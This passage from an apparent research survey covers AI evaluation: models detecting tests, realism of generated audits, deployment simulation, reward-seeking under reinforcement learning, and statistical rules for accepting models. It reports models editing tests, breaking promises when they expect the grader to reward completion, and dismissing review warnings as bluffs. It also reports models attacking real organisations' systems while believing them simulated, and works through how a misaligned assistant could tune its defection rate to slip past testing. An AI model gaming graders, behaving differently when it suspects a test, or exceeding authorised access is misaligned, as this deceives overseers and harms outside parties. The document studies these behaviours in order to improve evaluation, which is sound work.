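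Testers can widen the range of tests by bringing in ideas from outside the auditor. Anthropic says most of the work of writing seeds is brainstorming, which draws on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. It also asks other researchers to contribute seeds. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, the abstract led the same auditors to tests they had not devised without it.

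Slater and colleagues recommend piloting an audit with several auditor models, which would help where the models have different blind spots. But models trained on similar text may share some blind spots, and agreement between them would then make the audit's coverage look better than it is.

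## Whether models can tell generated tests from real use

An auditor model's habits limit which situations it tests and may also let the tested model recognise the test. In the game-theoretic model, tests were worthless, however many were run, if the system always recognised them. Researchers measure real models' ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, in three ways.

Researchers can show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation or from real use (*deployment*). They can count how often a model remarks, without prompting, that it might be in a test. Or they can use a *probe*, a simple formula that separates one kind of input from another based on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text.

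Researchers usually summarise the first and third measures with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Asking the model

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues set the baseline by testing whether nine leading models could tell evaluations from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The models' AUROC scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer task, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

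EvalDetectBench is a newer version of the same test, with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. A model answers up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output will probably go to a user or a grader. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. Twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6) at telling the two kinds of transcript apart. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so today's models would probably score higher.

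These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because the transcripts and questions differ. Needham and colleagues chose their questions by how well they worked on GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this can understate another model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Every model Li and colleagues tested was also less likely to mistake real conversations for tests if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. A benchmark whose deployment transcripts come mostly from Claude would therefore make models look better at spotting tests than they are.

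A model can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, because AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged real coding conversations and called them evaluations about half the time. The method also assumes that models answer honestly. A model could hide its awareness by deliberately answering wrongly, and nobody has yet tested for this.

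### Remarks, activations and how they disagree

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the other two measures on six models with downloadable weights. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they presented the situation as real use or as an evaluation. They used the average difference between the activations for the two versions as a direction, and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

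At the best layer of each model, the probe separated prompts in an honesty benchmark from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, but at some layers it did worse than chance. The models rarely mentioned the distinction. Of the 3,000 responses collected from each model on the honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% showed no sign of awareness of it.

The probe also did not predict which prompts would draw a remark. The correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19 in every model and at every layer, about what a random direction would give, though there were so few remarks that the probe had little to predict. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the "evaluation" side, three of the four models they tried it on made more such remarks. The internal signal can therefore affect what a model says, even though the model usually says nothing about it.

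Models can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often unprompted, so counting those remarks alone can wrongly suggest that awareness is falling. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* gave Claude models, acting as research assistants at an AI company, chances to sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 17.1%. When asked directly, however, the Opus model was slightly better at telling these tests from real use.

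Such counts are best read as a lower bound, because a model could suspect it is being tested without saying so. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models similarly let their own preferences bias estimates without admitting it in their reasoning.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several such measures across 37 open models and finds that most of them don't correlate with each other. When a model's behaviour suggests that it can detect tests, it is mostly reacting to the format of benchmarks, whereas the internal signal doesn't depend on format. A claim that one model is more aware than another therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

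Training can make models more aware that they are being tested, even if nobody intends it to. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a large training run in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The rate of this awareness rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, as an honest system does by definition. A high AUROC for recognising tests is therefore no evidence of gaming.

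There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced tests of alignment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often talked about being tested. The size of the effect is in dispute. Heidari and colleagues cite two 2026 papers titled *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*.

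In the comparison of 37 models, those that were better at detecting evaluations were less easily swayed by how a harmful request was framed. The rank correlation was −0.79, and differences in model size did not explain it. But this correlation can't show that detecting evaluations makes a model safer, because better training might produce both.

Researchers can use steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, to study whether believing it is being tested changes a model's behaviour. One experiment used a model deliberately trained to behave differently in tests. Steering it away from "evaluation" made it behave more as it would in deployment, even though the prompt still contained the sign of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains why such results are hard to interpret for ordinary models.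 The direction for "this is an evaluation" may overlap with the direction for "refuse this request", so steering along it could reduce refusals directly rather than by changing whether the model believes it is being tested.

The effect of suspecting a test may also depend on the kind of test the model suspects. A model that suspects a safety test has a reason to refuse a harmful request, but one that suspects a skill test has a reason to carry it out. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates the two suspicions in Qwen3-32B's reasoning and reports that suspecting a skill test predicts compliance. Averaging over both suspicions could hide their effects if they cancel out.

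### Why fresh items do not help

If a generator's simulated users all write more neatly than real people, generating more conversations does not make them harder to recognise as tests. During training, the extra conversations even give a model more examples from which to learn the generator's style.

A company's private tests provide a rough check, since a model shouldn't be able to recognise their items from memory. In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that they had asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled as evaluations 98.9% of the transcripts from a private set of questions and 99.5% of those from a private coding test, about the same as for well-known public tests. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of the format.

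The classifying model recognised 99.99% of roughly 10,000 transcripts from tests for scheming as evaluations, missing only about one. If a misaligned model could do as well while taking the tests, all 10,000 would constrain it about as much as a single test it couldn't recognise. This is a pessimistic reading, because the classifying model saw finished transcripts and had been told to look for evaluations. A model in the middle of a task has less evidence and may never consider whether it is being tested.

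Style is also hard to remove by editing. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with new ones written by other models. Conversations that began with Claude still looked more like deployment than those that began with GPT or Gemini, however many messages they replaced.

### Making generated tests more realistic

Petri's conversations are a natural target for improvement because the auditor makes up nearly everything in them. The UK AISI researchers found that the auditor could produce suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results when it had too little guidance. In an earlier study that used Petri, models judged the audit less realistic than a matching real transcript 95% of the time.

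Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests look more like real use by having the target model criticise them, in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Before each of its turns, the auditor drafts four candidate messages. A separate copy of the target explains how to make each one more realistic, and the auditor revises the messages. After two rounds, the copy picks the most realistic message and the audit continues.

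The researchers then showed pairs of transcripts to the target, one from an audit and one from real use, and recorded how often it ranked the audit as more realistic. If the target couldn't tell them apart, it would rank the audit higher 50% of the time.

| Target | Ordinary audit | Audit with criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
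| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped with all four models, but each could still usually identify the audit. The figures may overstate even this improvement, because the same model guided the revisions and judged the result. The method would also work badly on a model that gave misleading feedback to keep tests recognisable.

Revising the audits costs about as much as letting the auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried longer audits. These explored several branches of a conversation and turned up more worrying behaviour, but they were worse at disguising the test. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch beat real transcripts on realism only 18% of the time, compared with 28% for the revised audits on the same scenarios.

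Making a test more realistic can also make it less suited to its purpose, because ordinary conversations rarely contain the dilemma that the auditor wants to create. The revised audits followed their instructions less closely, especially when GPT-5.5 gave the feedback. Its feedback took the audit's purpose into account in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

Three of the models showed more worrying behaviour in the revised audits, and GPT-5.5 showed less. The revisions also changed the situations, so these results aren't clean evidence that awareness had distorted the original ones. The revisions replaced blunt harmful requests with gradual ones inside routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 went along with more often. The realistic versions also left out the crises that GPT-5.5 had tended to respond to with drastic steps.

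A simpler approach is to use real material in the tests. In the experiment by Slater and colleagues, giving auditors a real codebase hardly changed most of the realism ratings. Judges had already rated most audits between about 7 and 9 out of 10 without it. The comparisons with real transcripts suggest that these ratings are too high, since an audit can look plausible on its own but less realistic beside a real transcript.

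The UK AISI researchers also rebuilt the environment, copying the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They then had their auditor simulate ordinary tasks taken from the institute's own use of it. The models could barely tell these simulations from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the researchers used the same environment for the sabotage tests, every model could again tell the difference, presumably because of the task itself.

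Petri's auditor can rewind the conversation when the target says it suspects a test. This may produce a more convincing scenario, or it may only produce a branch in which the target still suspects a test but doesn't say so. The UK AISI researchers expect the second effect to be small for now, because auditors don't search very hard.

### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations instead of invented situations. They took conversations that users had with an earlier version of ChatGPT, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. New conversations arrive every day, so the supply of tests is practically unlimited.

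To see whether GPT-5.2 could recognise these tests, they used three measures. One was the classification described above. The others were how often its reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and how often it reasoned about the oversight process at all, which they call *metagaming*:

| Source of the transcript | Classified as an evaluation | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
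| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

By these measures, the simulation looked almost exactly like real use. Equal rates don't prove that the two are indistinguishable, since the model could be flagging different conversations in each. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations from its own deployment. Before a real release, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might take that as a clue that it is being tested. Still, this is much stronger evidence of realism than any generated audit has produced.

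The simulations also predicted behaviour after release. In the 13 cases where misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common in use, and where the simulations could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulations gave the right direction of change in 12 and the prompts in 7. Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

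Tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely send real emails or change real files. For coding work by OpenAI's own staff, a second model simulated the tools' output. A detector then saw the real and simulated versions side by side. When the second model had only the conversation to work from, the detector mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time. When the second model also had access to the original code, past tool outputs and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

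The method's main weakness is that it samples what users already do. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A failure may also depend on a new ability or tool that no past conversation involves. An auditor can search for such failures, but the situations it has to create are the ones models most easily recognise as tests.

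### Mistaking real systems for a test

All of this work tries to stop models from recognising tests, but models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. Claude models did this in 2026, during cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

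Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases in July. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment that added a fourth case. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

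The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the incident, in isolation, to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly said the system was real in only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence but explained it away when it had a task to finish.

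To test whether this belief was driving the model's actions, Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the network was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

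An internal research model showed a milder version of the same bias. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Its behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which it kept interacting with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

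Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found hints that Mythos 5 sometimes represented the network as real while describing it as simulated in its reasoning. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap between probe results and models' remarks. A model's stated belief about being in a test may therefore be a poor guide to what it has recognised.

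Models can also behave this way without being told that their surroundings are fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access.

Most research on evaluation awareness focuses on the risk that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, but these models took that suspicion as a reason to behave worse. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this, because many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

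Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 incident using a more elaborate tool related to Petri. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Opus 5 might therefore behave much better on a network it knew was real. But Mythos 5 had earlier mistaken real surroundings for fake ones, so the test's low realism is not enough to dismiss the result.

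## What happens when models are trained on generated tests

The simulations from which Claude may have learned to doubt its surroundings are generated tests used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes many tasks, so developers want generators that can produce both new tasks and a way to grade them.

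Developers also train models on tests of conduct. If an audit shows that a model deceives users, an obvious fix is to generate thousands of similar situations and reward honesty in them. OpenAI has rewarded broader traits, such as admitting uncertainty and staying open to correction, and reports that the gains extended beyond the areas it trained on. But a model that had only learned what such graders reward could show the same gains.

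### Same score, different aim

Suppose a generator produces a million coding tasks and the grader gives one point for code that works. One model writes working code because the user wants it. Another works out what the grader will check and writes working code to get the point. Their answers and scores are the same, so training reinforces both equally, and another million tasks would not change that.

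The two models differ only on tasks where the grader is wrong. If the grader accepts code that deletes a failing check, the second model deletes the check and gets the point, while the first may lose it. A person reading the code would notice the deletion, but training rewards it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four games with hidden loopholes, which models trained on them often learned to exploit without being told to. A generator with a faulty grader can put the same loophole in every task it produces.

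*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to tell the two kinds of model apart. It measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking how far the model's behaviour changes to match.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The simplest experiment would be to state in the prompt that the grader rewards one thing and the user wants another. But models can recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 did, and submitted the code the user would prefer, so the researchers learned little about what it would do in training.

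Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They made two copies of a model. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader favoured single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favoured double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers subtracted the second copy's rate of single quotation marks from the first's. The difference is zero if the model ignores both parties, positive if it follows the grader, and negative if it follows the leadership.

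The documents describe only what each party prefers. They never show a model acting on those preferences, because the copies might then just imitate it. The two parties also have to disagree, because in early trials with documents about a single party, models assumed that the other parties shared its view. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law.

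The researchers applied the method to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, from a run that trained for capabilities only. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the public version of o3.

In the best-known experiment, the copies learned opposite things about honesty. One set of documents had the grader rewarding task completion at any cost while the leadership demanded honesty, and the other set had the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

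| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, then made the promise and broke it.

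Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed the late checkpoint's behaviour. Documents about a ruthless grader didn't make it dishonest, because it had broken the promise about as often before reading them. A test that visibly rewards honesty would therefore have given a very misleading picture of this checkpoint. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second scenario, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports.

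### How far to trust the measurement

The honesty result compares two checkpoints in two scenarios. The evidence on coding style is broader, covering four checkpoints, three style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew over training when the researchers set the grader against users, the leadership or EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when they set those other parties against one another, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The gap in the grader's favour grew clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

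Højmark and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a known aim by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. It did worst on the version trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

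A better check used two models trained by others and supplied by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model had apparently learned to follow the grader's preferences in general, as well as to edit tests.

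All the evidence about growth over training comes from one run of one model family. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Either Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or the documents didn't change its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had needed many attempts to get the method working.

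*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment that doesn't depend on implanted beliefs. The prompt asks for an odd or even number and includes a hint that the other kind will earn the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one under every wording the researchers tried, even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which the model decoded by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint after a warning that a person would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff.

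The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. Safety training probably explains much of the difference, but people discussing the post disagreed about what that training had changed. One thought it had mostly worked for the right reasons. Another replied that the model had partly learned to recognise alignment tests, and cited its explicit reasoning about them when it didn't follow the hint. If so, training on generated alignment tests may have taught o3 to behave well when it recognises a test.

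### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

The 2026 blog post *Physics of RL* argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards succeeds in almost all environments, while narrow tricks work in only a few.

Its toy model sorts a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't. Suppose the first kind make up a share p of attempts and earn an average reward s, while the rest earn l. The overall average is ps + (1 − p)l. If training follows the slope of this average, it changes the log-odds of p at a rate proportional to

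p(1 − p)(s − l).

Reward-seeking therefore spreads as long as it earns more than the alternative, but very slowly while it is rare. Meanwhile, the model gets better at doing the task without thinking about the grader. It learns this *local skill* faster because most of its attempts use it. Both approaches can eventually earn full marks, so if the local skill catches up early enough, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it has spread.

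Suppose the advantage s − l starts at 0.5 and shrinks at a continuous rate of 50% per unit of training time. With a constant of proportionality of 1, reward-seeking that begins at 1% of attempts in a single environment ends at about 1.01%. Now add more environments, and let a tenth of the push towards reward-seeking in each one carry over to every other, while local skills stay where the model learned them. The number of environments needed for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts is then:

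| Reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 10% of attempts | about 120 |
| 1% | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 |

The post reports the same pattern for its fuller model, where the required variety plotted against the starting rate is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A low starting rate therefore gives little protection to a developer who keeps adding environments. When the post's simulations let environments differ in difficulty and similarity, reward-seeking still rose with variety, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

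A fixed training budget strengthens the effect. If a developer spreads a million attempts over ten environments, each gets 100,000, enough for the model to learn a trick that works only in that environment and takes 1,000 attempts to learn. If the developer spreads them over 10,000 environments, each gets 100, which is too few. In both cases, the model can learn a strategy that works everywhere from all million attempts.

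### From a toy model to measurement

These equations resemble the replicator dynamics that biologists use to describe how successful types spread in a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar equations for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In those equations, a response's probability changes in proportion to how common the response already is and to the feedback on it and on related responses. This supports the general form of the toy model but doesn't show whether reward-seeking has the advantage it needs.

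Researchers can also measure the pressure on a trait directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to split the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The selection part is the covariance between the trait and reward, and the transmission part covers changes in how the trait appears from one step to the next. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p)(s − l), as in the toy model. A trait can therefore spread because it happens to accompany success, even if it contributes nothing to it.

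The paper tested this on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. It tracked three features, which are patterns in the model's activations. At the start of training, one correlated positively with reward, one negatively, and one had a correlation near zero. The initial correlation predicted the direction in which a feature changed, but not how much it changed or the path it took. The features levelled off early, while the model's answers kept improving.

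In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and reports testing it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Correctly accounting for a past change is easier than predicting which trait will become dominant in a large training run.

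The o3 results show reward-seeking growing as one run continued. There was no comparison run of the same length on fewer environments, so the results don't test the prediction about variety.

### Objections to the toy model

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that transfer from different environments simply adds up, and that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is thinking about the grader. Dropping the last assumption would probably make reward-seeking more likely, since a reward-seeker also needs to be good at the task.

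A commenter on the post objected that the post's model ignores the resources needed to learn or use a skill. If reward-seeking still requires the full local skill in each environment, reasoning about the grader takes extra resources, and training should favour AI models that skip it. Training could instead favour reward-seeking, because one general strategy might need fewer resources than thousands of local ones.

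Another objection is that other things transfer well besides reward-seeking, including arithmetic, careful planning and checking one's work. The argument shows that variety favours whatever is general, which includes much that developers want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several other motivations would earn as much reward, so there is no special reason to expect reward-seeking.

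The model's starting point also matters. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, on which the toy model builds, the outcome depends on both selection and how likely each pattern was beforehand. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasises that a pattern with an early lead tends to extend it. By this account, a developer could use the same dynamics to protect good habits by instilling them before reinforcement learning.

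Several assumptions can be tested. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that training reward fell when researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader. This suggests that representing the grader helps a model earn extra reward, although the steering could also have lowered reward by making the model worse in other ways. How readily a tendency to cheat spreads from problem to problem seems to vary between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and reports that the tendency spread much more readily in OpenAI's open models than in Qwen 3. The same training set might therefore make one model a reward-seeker and leave another unaffected.

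*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would pick environments where reasoning about the grader gives a known advantage, train a model on each one separately, and measure how far the reasoning and the skills carry over. They would then train on larger and larger sets of environments to see whether reward-seeking becomes dominant even when it starts out rarer, as the theory predicts.

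### The case for variety

Narrow training also has well-documented problems. For example, the CoinRun agents' habit of running to the right would not have reliably earned reward if the coin's position had varied during training.

*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. The researchers combined simple reasoning environments into more complicated ones and compared training on the two sets. Reward rose faster on the original environments, but models trained on the combined ones did better on other benchmarks. The simple environments were easier to overfit, so a high training score was a poor measure of what the model had learned.

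Variety also helps before reinforcement learning begins. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained copies of a model on either similar or diverse worked solutions, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. On environments that the worked solutions hadn't covered, one model's copy trained on diverse solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems within eight attempts than its copy trained on similar ones. It solved 1,133 problems that the other copy missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved.

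This is good evidence that variety improves ability, but it doesn't show why the models try to solve the problems, since a reward-seeker would also benefit from better reasoning. As in the earlier example, both effects arise because a million attempts spread thinly give a model too little practice at narrow tricks but plenty at anything general. Whether the model learns to do the task or to please the grader probably depends on how often the grader's verdict differs from what the developer wants, and on which habit the model had first. More generated environments could make a model more reliable if their graders are sound, or teach it to look for exploits everywhere if their graders are exploitable.

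### Keeping some generators out of training

A developer who trains on generated tests can no longer take a high score on them at face value. The usual remedy is to train on tests from some generators and reserve other generators for testing. A reserved generator can expose a trick that works only on the training tests.

The reserved generator has to differ enough from the ones used in training. In the simulations behind *Physics of RL*, habits carry over more strongly between similar environments. If the same model writes the scenarios for both training and testing, and the same kind of judge scores them, the reserved tests may share the regularities that the model being tested has learned to exploit. The reserved generator also has to be kept out of every stage of training. In the experiment with worked solutions, the environments were new only relative to the first stage, because the reinforcement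 learning that followed included them. That was adequate for comparing two sets of worked solutions, but it would not be adequate for a final evaluation.

Reward-seeking is a harder case because a model that tries to infer what the grader rewards can do so even with a generator it has never seen, and it passes if it guesses correctly. To expose it, a reserved test must create a conflict between what the grader appears to reward and the intended behaviour, without the model recognising the conflict as a trap. The implanted beliefs created such a conflict for o3. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the method will work indefinitely, since a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs.

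A reserved generator can also lose its value without supplying any training examples. Suppose a model fails the reserved test and the developer tries various changes to its training. Say 5% of possible changes make the model honest, 20% teach it to pass this test without making it honest, and the rest have no effect. If the developer tries changes at random until the model passes, there is only a 20% chance that the model is honest. A participant in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* warned that AI companies risk doing this, for example by adjusting training by hand until a model mentions evaluations less often in Petri audits. A second reserved generator could detect some models that pass the first test without being honest, provided nobody has used its results to guide training.

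Tests also leak when published descriptions of them end up in the text that later models learn from. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, would probably support removing information about particular training environments and evaluations from that text, so that models are less likely to recognise them and know less about how to exploit them. Puria is more wary of removing general knowledge about how developers grade models. At present, models may follow automated graders to the letter but pay more attention to what people mean, because they can tell the two situations apart. A model that knew less about graders might start taking people too literally as well. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but gives it as an example of how hard the effects of such changes are to predict.

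## How often such tests reject honest systems

Even if a test generator is never used in training, its tests can still reject an honest model. Sometimes the test is badly designed. Alice's coin test, for example, rejected an expert who knew that the weather didn't behave like a coin. An honest system can also fail a well-designed test by making a mistake.

Suppose an honest coding assistant writes insecure code by accident once in 10,000 tasks, and its developer considers that good enough for release. If a single failure means rejection, the assistant's chances depend on how long the testing goes on:

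| Tests | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

With an unlimited supply of tests, this rule rejects every system that ever makes a mistake.

### Allowing a few failures

The tester can instead decide how many failures to allow. Say she wants to accept the honest assistant but reject a careless one that writes insecure code once in 1,000 tasks. Over 10,000 randomly drawn tests, the honest assistant fails one on average and the careless one fails ten. Her two error rates then depend on the cutoff:

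| Failures that lead to rejection | Chance of rejecting the honest assistant | Chance of accepting the careless one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 22% |

The cutoff must grow with the number of tests. If she keeps it at five but runs 100,000 tests, the honest assistant fails ten on average, and she rejects it 97% of the time. With a cutoff of 40, both error rates fall below one in a billion. More tests therefore make a rule based on the failure rate more accurate, while a rule that allows no failures eventually rejects every assistant.

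She doesn't have to fix the number of tests in advance. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, which update the verdict after every item. To use one, she would start with a score of 1. A failure is ten times as likely from the careless assistant, so each failure multiplies the score by 10. Each pass multiplies it by about 0.9991, so roughly 2,560 passes cancel one failure. She rejects the assistant if the score reaches 100. The honest assistant has at most a 1% chance of reaching that score, even if the testing never stops, while the careless one is certain to reach it eventually, usually after a few thousand tests. Like Alice's global category test at a fixed level, this rule can reject on any date with a small, known risk of error.

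The 1% guarantee assumes that each new item has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the honest assistant fail. An adaptive tester can easily break that assumption. If the assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks overall, but all its failures fall within 1% of tasks, it fails on 1 in 100 of those. A tester who finds those tasks and keeps testing them will see a failure rate ten times the one she set out to reject.

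A strategic model can also exploit a known cutoff by adjusting how often it defects. The misaligned assistant in the game-theoretic model can't tell tests from real use and gains nothing by complying. If the company runs 10,000 tests and rejects at the first failure, the assistant's best defection rate is about 1 in 10,000, and it passes 37% of the time. If the company rejects only at five failures, that rate rises to about 3.6 in 10,000, and the assistant passes 70% of the time. Tolerating accidental failures by honest models therefore nearly doubles the misaligned assistant's chance of release and more than triples the harm it does once released.

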